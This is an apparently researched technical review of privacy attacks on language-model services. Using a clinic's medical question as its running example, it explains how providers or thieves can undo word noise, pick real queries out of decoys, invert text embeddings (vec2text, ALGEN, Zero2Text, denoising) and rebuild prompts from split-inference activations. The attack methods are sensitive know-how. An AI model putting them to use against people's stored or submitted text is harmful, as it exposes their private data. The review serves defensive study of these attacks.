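If all ten words of the clinic's question are eligible, there is an 83% chance at ε = 4 that none of them changes, so the noise barely affects privacy or accuracy. At ε = 1, two or three words change on average, but "Parkinson's" is still sent unchanged 73% of the time. The clinic gains deniability, because the provider cannot be certain that any given word is real, but the answer becomes less reliable. If "arthritis" replaces "Parkinson's", the model may well reply that the patient can take the drug. Putting the real word back, as the client can do with a placeholder, would not fix this answer, because the advice is about the wrong disease.

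The rule also gives less privacy than its ε suggests. It meets the definition of local differential privacy when there are only two possible words. With 100 possible words, all treated alike, it would have to change a word about 64% of the time to reach ε = 4.

In the leak table, which uses ε = 4, adding noise to redaction helped somewhat with code and made no clear difference elsewhere. The researchers attribute the limited benefit to the fact that random noise rarely affects the words the detector missed.

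### Undoing the noise

Other systems change many more words and favour replacements with similar meanings. A provider that knows how the noise works can reason backwards from what it received. In *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024) derive the best possible guess from Bayes' rule. For a received word z in a context c, the attacker picks the original word x with the highest value of

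Pr(z | x) × Pr(x) × Pr(c | x, z)

How likely z is to have replaced x depends on how often the noise turns x into z, how common x is, and how well x fits the surrounding words. Suppose the provider receives "dementia", which the noise produces equally often from "epilepsy" and "Parkinson's". If epilepsy is twice as common in such prompts, it looks like the better guess based on frequency alone. But if the prompt also mentions levodopa, and the rest of the prompt is therefore 50 times as likely to accompany Parkinson's, the odds become 25 to 1 for Parkinson's.

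On film reviews at ε = 4, this method recovered about half of the sensitive words. The attacker needed to know the noise procedure and have some similar text for the method to learn from, and a model provider would easily have both. A version that ignored context did only about 5% worse, but in another setting context raised the theoretical limit by 30%.

Language models can also try to restore a noisy text as a whole. In *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed that models could connect noisy passages with the originals. But those originals came from the models' training data, which makes the task easier than restoring a private prompt.

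Meisenbacher and colleagues used language models to restore noisy Yelp reviews by ten authors, with mixed results. GPT-4o-mini brought the reviews much closer to their original meaning. A classifier trained to recognize the authors was right for 95% of the clean reviews and 43% of the noisy ones. Its accuracy on the noisy reviews fell to 33% after GPT-4o-mini restored them, presumably because the model had written over the author's style, but rose to 58% after Gemini 2.0 Flash restored them. The researchers suggest that clients run such a restoration themselves before they release a text. The noise was weak protection against an attacker who prepared for it. A classifier trained on noisy reviews recognized the author 83% of the time.

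### Hiding among decoys

In *Ask in the Crowd*, Liu and colleagues (a different team from the one that tested routers) combine noise with decoys. Their system, DP-SPD, dates from November 2026. The client's software does the following:

1. It splits the query into a beginning and an ending.
2. It adds noise to the list of numbers that represents each token of the beginning, and finds the tokens closest to the result.
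3. A small language model on the client's computer reads this noisy beginning and writes several new endings for it.
4. The software adds noise to the real ending and to the invented ones, attaches them all to the same noisy beginning, shuffles the batch and notes where the real query ended up.
5. The provider answers every query in order. The client keeps the answer at the position it noted and throws the others away.

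If the clinic's software split its question in the middle and used four decoys, the provider might receive this:

1. Can a woman of 62 with high blood pressure take ibuprofen?
2. Can a woman of 62 get a shingles vaccine this winter?
3. Can a woman of 62 with Parkinson's disease take metoclopramide?
4. Can a woman of 62 start lifting weights at home?
5. Can a woman of 62 with kidney stones drink coffee?

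Only the clinic knows that it wants the third answer. But the provider can read all five questions, and each gives the patient's age and sex. The decoys protect only the end of the question, so if the clinic had written "My patient has Parkinson's disease. Can she take metoclopramide?", the diagnosis would have been in every query. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed split is a weakness and suggest that a later version could move sensitive details towards the end.

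The example shows no noise because the noise often changes almost no tokens. DP-SPD can send the noisy numbers directly to a server that accepts them, but for an ordinary API it has to turn them back into tokens. At ε = 3, this changed 18 of 20,199 tokens in one set of texts and 323 of 262,051 in another, so about 99.9% stayed the same. *Reconstruction Attack-Resistant Inference Paradigm for LLM Cloud Services* by Ye, Luo and colleagues (2026) offers a likely reason. They found that tokens lie very far apart in the space of these numbers, so a token with some noise added is usually still closest to itself. But in a test with a different model on the client's side, about 22% of tokens changed.

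Decoys provide most of the privacy protection. In the formal analysis, the privacy loss for the ending shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(k + 1), where k is the number of decoys, so the client can add less noise. In one test with nine decoys and an overall target of ε = 3, the software added only as much noise to the ending as ε = 7.8 requires.

### Three attempts to find the real query

The researchers attacked their own system in three ways. One attack measures how natural each query looks to a language model and uses that to guess which is real. Another converts the noisy numbers back into the nearest tokens before guessing. The third uses GPT-4o-mini to guess the real query from the whole batch and try to reconstruct the original.

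| How often the attacker picked the real query | 9 decoys | 19 decoys | 29 decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guess | 10% | 5% | 3.3% |
| Naturalness, decoys differ in the last 20% of the text | 26.5% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Naturalness, decoys differ in the last 80% | 7.8% | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| Inverting the noisy numbers | 8.0% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, standard test texts | 22.7% | 13.3% | 10.3% |
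| GPT-4o-mini, real chat queries | 20.0% | 13.0% | not tested |

(The naturalness and inversion results are for film reviews.)

Decoy quality matters a lot. When the researchers filled the endings with random words, the naturalness attack found the real review 98% of the time. Against DP-SPD's decoys it succeeded 13.5% of the time on average, compared with about 6% for blind guessing. Adding more decoys hardly helped when the endings were short. With 29 decoys, the attacker was still right in a fifth of cases, more than six times the chance rate.

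The inversion attack's low success rate is weak evidence that the decoys work. The attack also succeeded only about 9% of the time against random-word decoys, which the naturalness attack detected almost every time, so the inversion attack seems to be poor at identifying the real prompt. The score also counts only correct choices and does not measure how much of the text the attacker could read.

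GPT-4o-mini did at least twice as well as chance in every test. On the real chat queries with nine decoys, it picked the right query 20% of the time and wrote out the exact original 18% of the time, so it apparently reconstructed nearly every query it identified. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even when it came out in 2024, and a provider with a current model would probably do better.

### What the decoys cost

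DP-SPD barely reduced answer quality. On real chat queries at ε = 3, Qwen3-32B got 72.6% of factual questions right both with and without it, and its open-ended answers scored 4.716 out of 5 in both cases. Identical scores make sense if nearly every token arrives unchanged. Older word-noise methods scored between 37% and 44% on the factual questions, though the researchers tested their own simplified versions.

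When the noise is stronger, decoys also improve accuracy. At ε = 1.5, noise alone cut accuracy in judging film reviews from 82% to 66%. Adding 29 decoys and treating the whole text as the ending raised it to 81%, because the same overall privacy budget then required less noise.

The main drawback of decoy queries is the extra computation. For a text of 1,024 tokens, one query took the server 175 milliseconds, and 25 separate queries took 3,868. If all 25 shared the first 80% of the text, the server could process that part once and reuse its KV cache, which cut the time to 1,003 milliseconds, still almost six times as long as one query. Sharing that much text also means that the decoys differ only in the last 20%, the setting in which the naturalness attack worked best. An ordinary API would presumably bill the client for all 25 answers too.

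Liu and colleagues tested single queries, not conversations. If the clinic then asked which other nausea drug its patient could take, that follow-up would fit only one of the five questions above.

### No free lunch

*No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* by Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) addresses whether a better random disguise could avoid the trade-off between privacy and good answers. The theorem concerns a client that randomly distorts its prompt before sending it to a black-box API run by an honest-but-curious provider.

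*Leakage* is how much more of the prompt an attacker recovers from the disguised version than from an unrelated text. *Loss* is how much less useful the model's output becomes when the prompt is disguised. Let P be the probability distribution of the original prompt's embeddings, Q the distribution of the disguised prompt's embeddings, and N the distribution of embeddings unrelated to the prompt. The total variation distance TV measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

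The proof has three steps. Leakage is at least C₁ × TV(Q, N), because a disguised prompt that differs from unrelated text tells the attacker something. Loss is at least C₂ × TV(P, Q), because distortion makes the output less useful. And the way from P to N through Q cannot be shorter than the direct way, so TV(P, Q) + TV(Q, N) ≥ TV(P, N). Together these give

(C₂/C₁) × leakage + loss ≥ C₂ × TV(P, N)

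The right-hand side does not depend on the disguise. For example, if both constants were 0.5 and TV(P, N) were 0.8, leakage and loss would add up to at least 0.4. A client that limited leakage to 0.1 would then face a loss of at least 0.3.

The result assumes that the numerical representation preserves distances between prompts reasonably well, that the attacker's guesses improve at a certain rate and, most importantly, that only a limited share of the disguised prompts are almost as useful as the best prompt. This last assumption is close to the conclusion itself, because it requires distortion to make prompts less useful.

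Nobody has measured the theorem's constants for a real service, so a client cannot use it to calculate how much accuracy they would lose for a given amount of privacy. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 at 24 noise levels and found that loss fell as leakage rose. But the measured leakage stayed below 0.01 on a scale that goes up to 1, so the experiment covered only a small part of the trade-off.

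When its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out any random disguise that brings both leakage and loss close to zero. It does not apply to encryption or to *multi-party computation*, in which several servers jointly process data that none of them can read alone. It also does not account for the amount of computation required, which is the main drawback of DP-SPD's decoys.

It also doesn't stop a client from removing details that the model doesn't need, because the assumption that distortion makes the answer less useful is false in that case. The clinic could ask whether metoclopramide is safe in Parkinson's disease. The answer would be just as useful, and the provider would not learn the patient's age or sex, or even that the question was about a particular patient.

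## Text embeddings: vec2text and its 2026 test on commercial models

If the clinic gives a database company only the embeddings of its old notes, the main risk of inversion comes from that company and from anyone who copies the embeddings. A service that computes the embeddings, such as OpenAI's embedding API, has already received the text. If the clinic computes them itself with an open model, the database company may be the only outsider that holds anything derived from the notes.

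The operator also receives the embeddings of the clinic's searches. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) point out in *Embedding Inference Attack* that such searches can contain medical details even if every document in the database is public. Searches are also short, and short texts are the easiest to recover.

### Guess, embed, compare, correct

No formula leads back from an embedding to its text, but anyone who can use the embedding model can check a guess by embedding it and comparing the two vectors. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If φ is the embedding model and e is the embedding in the attacker's hands, the attacker wants the text x with the highest value of

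cos(φ(x), e)

There are far too many possible texts to try them all. The method called vec2text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, searches in rounds:

1. A trained model reads the target embedding and writes a first guess.
2. The attacker embeds the guess.
3. A second model, the corrector, takes the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two, and writes a new guess.
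4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the embeddings match or stop getting closer.

Both models learn from millions of texts whose embeddings the attacker already has. The corrector learns which changes in wording correspond to which differences between embeddings.

In one example, the hidden text was a Wikipedia sentence about the German glass artist Nabo Gass. The first guess had the right name but the wrong birthday and birthplace, and its similarity to the target was 0.85. The second had the right year and profession, with a similarity of 0.99. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth matched the text exactly.

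An attacker can usually tell when a guess is exactly right. Different texts hardly ever have the same embedding, so if the similarity between the guess's embedding and the original's is exactly 1, the guess is almost certainly the original text.

Exact recovery depends heavily on the comparison in each round. After 50 rounds, a corrector that Morris and colleagues trained with the embeddings of its own guesses recovered 52% of texts exactly, compared with 4.2% for one trained without them.

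### Results from 2023

Vec2text became known for recovering 92% of 32-token passages exactly, a result from its strongest setting. The passages came from Wikipedia, the attack had trained on five million other Wikipedia passages, and the embedding model was GTR-base, which anyone can download. The attack ran for 50 rounds and kept several candidate texts in each round instead of one. The table shows how much this wider search affected recovery, and how the attack did on ada-002, OpenAI's embedding model at the time.

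| Exact match in 2023 | First guess | 50 rounds, one candidate | 50 rounds, several candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| OpenAI ada-002, web passages, about 32 tokens | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| OpenAI ada-002, web passages, about 81 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

The training data was cheap. At 2023 prices, OpenAI charged about $35 to embed five million passages of 70 tokens each.

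Morris and colleagues also tried the attack on hospital notes from the MIMIC-III research database. The database contains no real names, so they used a version in which other researchers had inserted fake ones. They cut each note to 32 tokens. Vec2text recovered 89% of the full names but only 26% of the notes exactly. In a note about an intubated infant, it changed the name Rhona Arntson to "Rhona Arpson" but recovered the infant's condition correctly. It recovered general hospital words such as "transferred" better than specific terms such as "hypoxic".

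### The 2026 test

Elaasar and Lopes tested vec2text on two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They trained a separate attack for each model on 8.8 million web passages. On five graphics cards, training took 32 hours for GTR-base and about 61 hours for each commercial model.

They then ran the attacks on 800 texts in each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long. The general instructions were requests to an AI assistant. The health-related instructions came from the same collection, but each contained one of 15 keywords, such as "patient" or "disease". The clinic's question about metoclopramide would have qualified as health-related, since it has 63 characters and contains "disease".

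| Exact match in 2026 | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| The general instructions, reworded | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The attack recovered the most from OpenAI's embeddings in every category. With 800 texts, the sampling error is about 3.5 percentage points for the 47.4% and 3 points for the 24.5%, which is too small to explain the large gaps. But Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once, and a second run might give somewhat different results. OpenAI's vectors are also the longest, with 1,536 numbers against 1,024 for Mistral and 768 for GTR-base, but the models differ in too many other ways to conclude that longer vectors leak more.

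Health questions may have been easy to recover because many follow the same pattern, such as asking for the symptoms of an illness. An attack that has learned the pattern only has to identify the illness. Clinical notes are full of abbreviations and fragments, so the 47.4% figure does not apply to them. It is more relevant to questions a clinic's staff might type into a search box.

All the prose categories scored above 87 out of 100 on BERTScore, the measure that tolerates paraphrase. It's hard to know how good these scores are, because the study did not test what the attack would write without a useful embedding. A model trained on millions of passages can produce plausible English about common topics on its own.

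The low exact-match rates for code do not show that embeddings protect it. A reconstruction with one wrong bracket counts as a failure, and the snippets were only a line or two long. The study did not check whether the reconstructions revealed the code's purpose or any names or values in it.

### Why 47% is not a drop from 92%

The comparison would be misleading because exact match on Wikipedia text was 92% in 2023 and 9% in 2026, even though both tests used the same embedding model, GTR-base.

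The 2026 test used a much weaker version of the attack, trained on general web passages instead of Wikipedia and limited to five corrections with a single candidate text. In 2023, using one candidate instead of several had alone cut the rate from 92% to 41%.

The 2026 test should have been easier in some ways, because most texts of 60 to 80 characters are well under 32 tokens and the matching rule ignored capital letters. A closer comparison is a 2023 test on Quora questions, which averaged 16 tokens and came from a source outside the training data. Vec2text recovered 66% of those exactly.

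The 2026 figures show what a fairly modest attack can do. Elaasar and Lopes say that more training or a longer search might change the results, and that a different attack might rank the three models differently. Their table does not show that commercial embeddings have become safer since 2023.

### What the attacker needs

Training vec2text takes millions of text–embedding pairs, which an attacker can buy from the company that sells the embeddings. GEIA, an attack that Haoran Li, Mingshi Xu and Yangqiu Song published in 2023, is also trained on such pairs, but it reconstructs the text in a single attempt.

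*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) also trains on pairs, but works on the whole text at once. The attack starts with 32 blanks and fills them in over eight passes, guided by the target embedding. It does not use the embedding model during these passes, so the company that sells the embeddings would see only the purchase of the training data. Xiao reports that 75% to 81% of tokens were correct, depending on the embedding model. At 81%, about six tokens in 32 are wrong, and only about one text in 750 would be completely correct if the errors were independent. Real errors cluster, so the true share is probably higher.

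Other methods are for an attacker who has no access to the embedding model but has obtained a few stored texts together with their embeddings. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024), or TEIA, uses such pairs to train a substitute for the hidden model. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, use them to translate between two models. The attacker first trains a text generator for an embedding model of their own. They then look for a matrix W, a table of multipliers, that turns the victim's embeddings into the attacker's embeddings of the same texts as closely as possible. If v is a text's embedding in the victim's model and a is its embedding in the attacker's, W is the matrix that minimizes the sum of

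‖a − vW‖²

over the leaked pairs. This is ordinary least-squares fitting and takes a single step. The attacker can then multiply any other stolen embedding by W and give the result to the generator.

With a single leaked pair, the attack's ROUGE-L score was about 10 out of 100, compared with 7 for random vectors, so Chen and colleagues are generous in calling it partially successful. With 1,000 pairs, the score for OpenAI's embeddings rose to 41, but it fell to about 19 when the texts came from a different source than the generator's training data.

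An attacker who can query the embedding model can also work without any pairs. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSInvert, in which an ordinary language model writes a rough candidate text and keeps rephrasing it to bring its embedding closer to the target. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the same name that builds up a text word by word. A language model proposes continuations, and the attacker sends some of them to the embedding model. The attacker also uses the returned embeddings to fit a translation between embedding models, like ALGEN's, and can then estimate the scores of the other candidates without paying for more queries.

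These methods recover the subject better than the wording. For a hidden text about BACnet, a communication protocol for heating and other building systems, Zero2Text produced a passage that named the protocol and correctly explained its use in building automation, but in different words. Zero2Text's ROUGE-L score on OpenAI's embeddings was about 26. Kim and colleagues report that one of its BLEU scores was 6.4 times as high as vec2text's, but they had given vec2text only 1,000 training pairs. The comparison therefore shows that vec2text fails without enough data, but doesn't show that Zero2Text beats a properly trained version.

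| Method | Text–embedding pairs | Queries for each text to invert |
|---|---|---|
| vec2text | 5 million or more | up to several thousand |
| Xiao's diffusion method | 2 million | none |
| GEIA | about 100,000 | none |
| TEIA | up to 8,000, leaked | none |
| ALGEN | 1 to 1,000, leaked | none |
| ZSInvert | none | repeated queries |
| Zero2Text | none | about 2,200 |

The last column matters for large databases. Zero2Text costs almost nothing to try on one stolen embedding, but a million embeddings would take over 2 billion queries, which the embedding company might notice. An attacker with a whole database has more reason to use a method that requires training, since the training is done only once.

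Most of these attackers have to know which embedding model the victim uses, but keeping its name secret is a weak defence. A database operator can often narrow it down from the length of the vectors, and Raelijohn and colleagues showed that even an outsider who sees no vectors can identify it. They sent queries to a search system with publicly available documents and compared its results with those each candidate model would return. Nonsense strings and instructions such as "Short answer only" can be useful queries because different models match them with different documents.

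### Long texts and near misses

Nearly all the high scores come from texts of 32 tokens or fewer, about two dozen words. An embedding has the same number of entries whether it represents a sentence or a page, so a longer text leaves fewer entries per word. In the 2023 tests on OpenAI's model, exact matches fell from 61% at 32 tokens to 8% at 81 tokens, though the longer reconstructions still had most of the right words (BLEU 55). On scientific abstracts of about 127 tokens, BLEU was only 17. Morris and colleagues tested nothing longer than 128 tokens, although embedding models often accept thousands.

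A full page of clinical notes is much harder to reconstruct from its embedding than a search query. But applications often split documents into passages before embedding them, and shorter passages make searches more precise but are also easier to reconstruct.

Chen and colleagues also checked how well ALGEN recovered names, dates and numbers from OpenAI's embeddings, which overlap scores do not show. On a scale of 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed and invented items, ALGEN scored 34 for organizations, 15 for numbers and 14 for dates. It can recover a text's topic even when its output is in a different language. It produced "a chemical compound composed of carbon" from the embedding of a French phrase about an organic compound containing only carbon.

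An operator who can use the same embedding model may not need to reconstruct any text. They could embed "Parkinson's disease" and look at which of the clinic's vectors are nearby, a risk that exact-match rates do not measure.

### Adding noise to the vectors

A client can add a small random number to each entry of an embedding before storing it. This is meant to stop an attacker from recovering the words while keeping the embeddings of similar texts close enough for search to work.

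In 2023, adding noise to embeddings looked like a promising defense. When Morris and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, search quality fell by only 2%, while the BLEU score of the reconstructions fell from 80 to 10. At 0.1, both the attack and the search stopped working. The researchers cautioned that they had trained the attack only on clean embeddings and that it might do better if trained on noisy ones.

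*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, August 2026) tested an attack designed for noisy embeddings. In its threat model, the attacker can query the embedding service but also gets noisy vectors back. This is a problem for vec2text because the difference between the target and guess embeddings then contains noise from both. As the guesses improve, the real difference shrinks but the noise does not, so the corrector starts adjusting the text to fit the noise.

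Their solution is to clean the vectors before inverting them. Let z be the clean embedding, y the noisy one and h a program that removes noise. A good h brings h(y) close to z, but the attacker never sees z and cannot measure the error directly. A statistical result called Stein's unbiased risk estimate makes this unnecessary. For a vector with d entries and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the squared error ‖h(y) − z‖² is on average equal to

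‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

where div h(y), the divergence, measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. The formula contains only things that the attacker knows. A program that leaves y unchanged is an easy check. The first term is then zero and the divergence is d, so the formula gives 2dσ² − dσ² = dσ², which is the average squared length of the noise. The attacker can train h to make this estimate as small as possible, then train vec2text on the cleaned vectors.

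| BLEU score at noise level 0.01 | GTR-base | GTE-base |
|---|---|---|
| vec2text without any noise, for comparison | 63 | 44 |
| vec2text trained on clean embeddings | 13 | 8 |
| vec2text trained on noisy embeddings | 19 | 12 |
| vec2text with noise removal | 49 | 32 |

GTE-base is another open embedding model. Removing the noise restored over 70% of the original score for both models. On medical multiple-choice questions, which were not in the training data, BLEU was 49, compared with 67 without noise. The attack still scored 40 when the noise was twice as strong as in training. These tests again used texts of at most 32 tokens.

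The same study tested ZSInvert on the noisy vectors. The texts it reconstructed had embeddings fairly close to the originals, but the BLEU score was only about 1. This fits the pattern that methods without training recover little of the exact wording, though ZSInvert was mainly built for an easier test than noisy vectors.

Stronger noise seems to weaken the attack only partly while making the embeddings much less useful. When Chen and colleagues added noise at a level of 0.05 to OpenAI's embeddings, ALGEN's ROUGE-L score fell from 38 to 21, but the accuracy of a classifier that used the embeddings fell from 74.5% to 49.5%, not far above the 40.5% it reached with random vectors.

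The evidence on differential privacy, which sets the amount of noise according to a privacy budget, is more mixed than the studies' conclusions suggest. Chen and colleagues write that none of the defences they tested works, partly because ALGEN kept more than a quarter of its ROUGE-L score under differential privacy. But ALGEN scored about the same on random vectors (12) as on the protected embeddings (11 to 13), so it had apparently extracted no information from the protected ones. They also report that classification hardly suffered at a privacy budget of 12. If so, the defence did well against this attack, although they did not test search, and ALGEN is not designed to remove noise.

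Kim and colleagues also conclude that differential privacy fails, this time against Zero2Text, but they tested much larger privacy budgets. Their strictest setting was 0.25 per entry, or 384 for one of OpenAI's 1,536-entry vectors, compared with a maximum of 12 in the other study. That setting still cut Zero2Text's ROUGE-L score from 26 to 14. It is not yet known whether a stricter budget would keep search useful and also withstand an attack with noise removal.

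### Scrambling the vectors

Instead of adding noise, the clinic could scramble every embedding in the same secret way, for example by shuffling its entries or multiplying it by a secret matrix. Shuffling does not change the similarity between vectors, so search still works if the clinic shuffles its queries the same way.

Chen and colleagues found that neither shuffling nor a secret matrix stopped ALGEN. On OpenAI's embeddings, the ROUGE-L score fell from 38 to 34 with shuffling and to 32 with the matrix. If W translates the original embeddings into the attacker's, and the clinic has multiplied them by a secret matrix T, then T⁻¹W translates the scrambled ones. ALGEN's least-squares step fits this combined matrix directly to the leaked pairs, so the attacker doesn't need to know T.

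This argument depends on the attacker having texts paired with their scrambled embeddings. For an attacker without such pairs, the embedding of even a perfect guess would no longer match the target, so scrambling should be more useful against methods that rely on queries alone. The study did not test that case.

### Controlling who has the vectors

Elaasar and Lopes recommend access controls and retention rules that suit the text behind the embeddings. The clinic therefore needs to give the vectors the same protection as patient records. It also has to delete a note's embedding when it deletes the note, or it may leave a recoverable copy behind.

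Access controls can keep out thieves and other customers, but the database operator normally needs usable vectors to run a search. Morris and colleagues mention earlier work on comparing embeddings under homomorphic encryption, which would let the operator search the vectors without decrypting them.

The clinic may not need an outside operator for a small collection. At 4 bytes per number, 100,000 passages embedded with text-embedding-3-small take up about 614 megabytes, which fits easily on a laptop.

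## Activations sent in place of text

A laptop can hold the clinic's embeddings, but it can't run the largest language models. With split inference, the clinic's computer runs only the first few layers of a model and sends the resulting activations, instead of text, to the provider's server, which runs the rest. If the activations are sent unaltered, the provider can usually reconstruct the complete prompt from them.

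### How split inference works

According to Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, the client and the server divide the work like this:

1. The client's computer looks up the list of numbers for each token of the prompt and passes these lists through the first layers.
2. It sends the server the resulting activations, one for each token.
3. The server runs the remaining layers and picks the next token.
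4. The two sides repeat this for every further token of the answer.

Split inference requires little computing power from the client, keeps the client's text on its own computer, and lets the model company keep most of its model private. But the server selects every word of the answer, so split inference can protect the privacy of the input at most.

One activation per token also reveals much more than one embedding for the whole passage. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 entries. If each word in the clinic's ten-word question is one token, the server receives 40,960 numbers, compared with 1,536 for an embedding from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. For a 50-token text, the server would receive 204,800 numbers, while the embedding would stay the same length.

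The order of the activations helps an attacker even more than their number. The first activation depends only on the first token, the second on the first two, and so on, so an attacker can work out the text one token at a time. This is not possible with a text embedding, which mixes all the words together.

### A theorem about unique activations

An attacker can be sure of a reconstruction only if no other prompt produces the same activations. Several operations inside a language model can turn different inputs into the same output, so researchers often assumed that some information about the prompt gets lost on the way. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens. (A function is *injective* if different inputs always give different outputs.)

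Let r(s; θ) be the final activation of the last token when a model with weights θ reads the prompt s. The theorem states that, with probability one,

s ≠ s′ implies r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length. It has these conditions:

- The model reads from left to right, so each token takes in information only from itself and earlier tokens.
- The vocabulary and the maximum length are finite.
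- All the model's operations are *real-analytic*, a strong form of smoothness that rules out functions with sharp corners.
- The weights start at random values drawn from a continuous distribution.
- Training consists of a finite number of steps of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce errors, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

To prove it, Nikolaou and colleagues take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights:

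D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. The researchers construct one choice of weights for which the two activations differ, so D is not zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of making D zero. The last part of the proof shows that a training step can stretch and bend the space of possible weights but cannot flatten it onto a set with no volume.

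Someone can still build a model that breaks the rule, for example by giving two tokens the same row in the first table. The theorem also covers only plain gradient descent, including the small-batch version. Companies usually train large models with more elaborate methods such as Adam.

The experiments suggest that this gap makes little difference. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the activations of 100,000 prompts in six models, about 5 billion pairs, and found no matches. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, both far above their threshold of 0.000001 for a match. They then took the ten prompts with the most similar activations, added every possible next token to each, and again found no matches among up to 343 billion pairs per model.

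The theorem applies to exact numbers, but computers round them. At 16 bits per entry, an activation with 4,096 entries can take at most 2^65,536 different values. Each token from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 contributes at most 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible activations, and some prompts must produce the same activation. But nearly all of these prompts would be gibberish, and the limit matters only if the attacker has just the last activation.

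### From 10^250 sequences to five million candidates

A fingerprint belongs to only one person, but it doesn't tell the police that person's name. They have to compare it with the prints of possible suspects. An activation has the same limitation. With 100,000 possible tokens and 50 positions, there are

100,000^50 = 10^250

possible prompts, and no computer could try them all. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that the last activation on its own determines the prompt in principle, but they leave the search for an efficient method to future work.

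In split inference, the provider has the activation at every position, which makes the search far easier. Suppose the clinic sends the activations of its question about metoclopramide. The first activation depends only on the first token, so the provider can run each token in the vocabulary through the client's layers and find that only "Can" produces the same numbers. It then tries every token after "Can" and finds "a". By the seventh position it has recovered "Can a woman of 62 with", and it can tell that the next token is "Parkinson's" rather than "diabetes" by checking which one matches the activation.

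The provider never has to search for two unknown tokens at once, so the number of candidates adds up instead of multiplying. For 50 positions, it is at most

50 × 100,000 = 5,000,000

The provider can also use an ordinary language model to try likely tokens first. After "Can a woman of 62 with", the model would rank names of diseases far above "Tuesday".

### A thousand prompts

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) tested this method on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*. In the conference version, *Hidden No More* (2025), they call the method conceptually simple but say that, to their knowledge, nobody had shown before that it works in practice.

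The researchers assumed an honest-but-curious party that has the model's weights and receives the activations from one layer. They tested on 1,000 educational web passages, each cut to at most 50 tokens, from a collection newer than the models' training data. They had used 50 other texts to set the tolerance for a match.

Unlike vec2text, the method needs no training. With Gemma, it recovered the exact text of all 1,000 passages at each of the six layers tested, from the 1st to the 26th. With Llama, it recovered the exact text of every passage up to layer 16, of 99.9% at layer 21 and of 99.7% at layer 26.

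Trying likely tokens first cut the average number of candidates per position to about 100. This order and the reuse of earlier calculations reduced the time for a 50-token prompt from many hours to about two minutes. The order also caused the few errors. When the prompt contained an unexpected line break or hyphen, or an accidental repetition such as "the price price was high", the program sometimes accepted a likely but wrong token before it reached the right one. Searching the whole vocabulary would avoid these errors but take longer.

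Nikolaou and colleagues built a similar method, SipIt, on their theorem. It chooses which tokens to try using the model's gradients, which show how a change in the input would change the activation. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens in an average of 28 seconds each, compared with over an hour when trying tokens in random order. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method doesn't depend on the text making sense.

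The earlier method of Thomas and colleagues stops as soon as a candidate token is close enough, so the SipIt paper isn't quite right to describe it as having to score the whole vocabulary before choosing a token. SipIt's advantage over that method is its mathematical guarantee.

### Weights, rounding, length and depth

Both methods require the attacker to run candidate tokens through the same layers that the client runs. The provider can normally do this because it supplied those layers. If the model is open-weight, anyone else who obtains the activations can do it too. An outsider who intercepts activations from a closed model cannot use either method directly.

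The activations the attacker computes may differ slightly from the client's, even for the same text. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Graphics cards do many additions at once in an order that can vary, and different hardware adds further variation. So the attacker looks for the closest match.

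Nikolaou and colleagues worked out how much error this approach can tolerate. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the activations of any two candidate tokens at a given position, and let e be the error in the activation that the attacker holds. SipIt still finds the right token if

‖e‖ < Δ/2

because the activation is then closer to the right candidate than to any other. Rounding errors are usually well within this limit. The same inequality sets a minimum for any defence that adds noise, since a disturbance below Δ/2 gives no protection at all against this method.

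Storing the model's weights at lower precision did not protect prompts much either. Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights. It recovered all 50 test prompts, each only ten tokens long, from both models, taking about two minutes per prompt for Mistral and nine for Llama.

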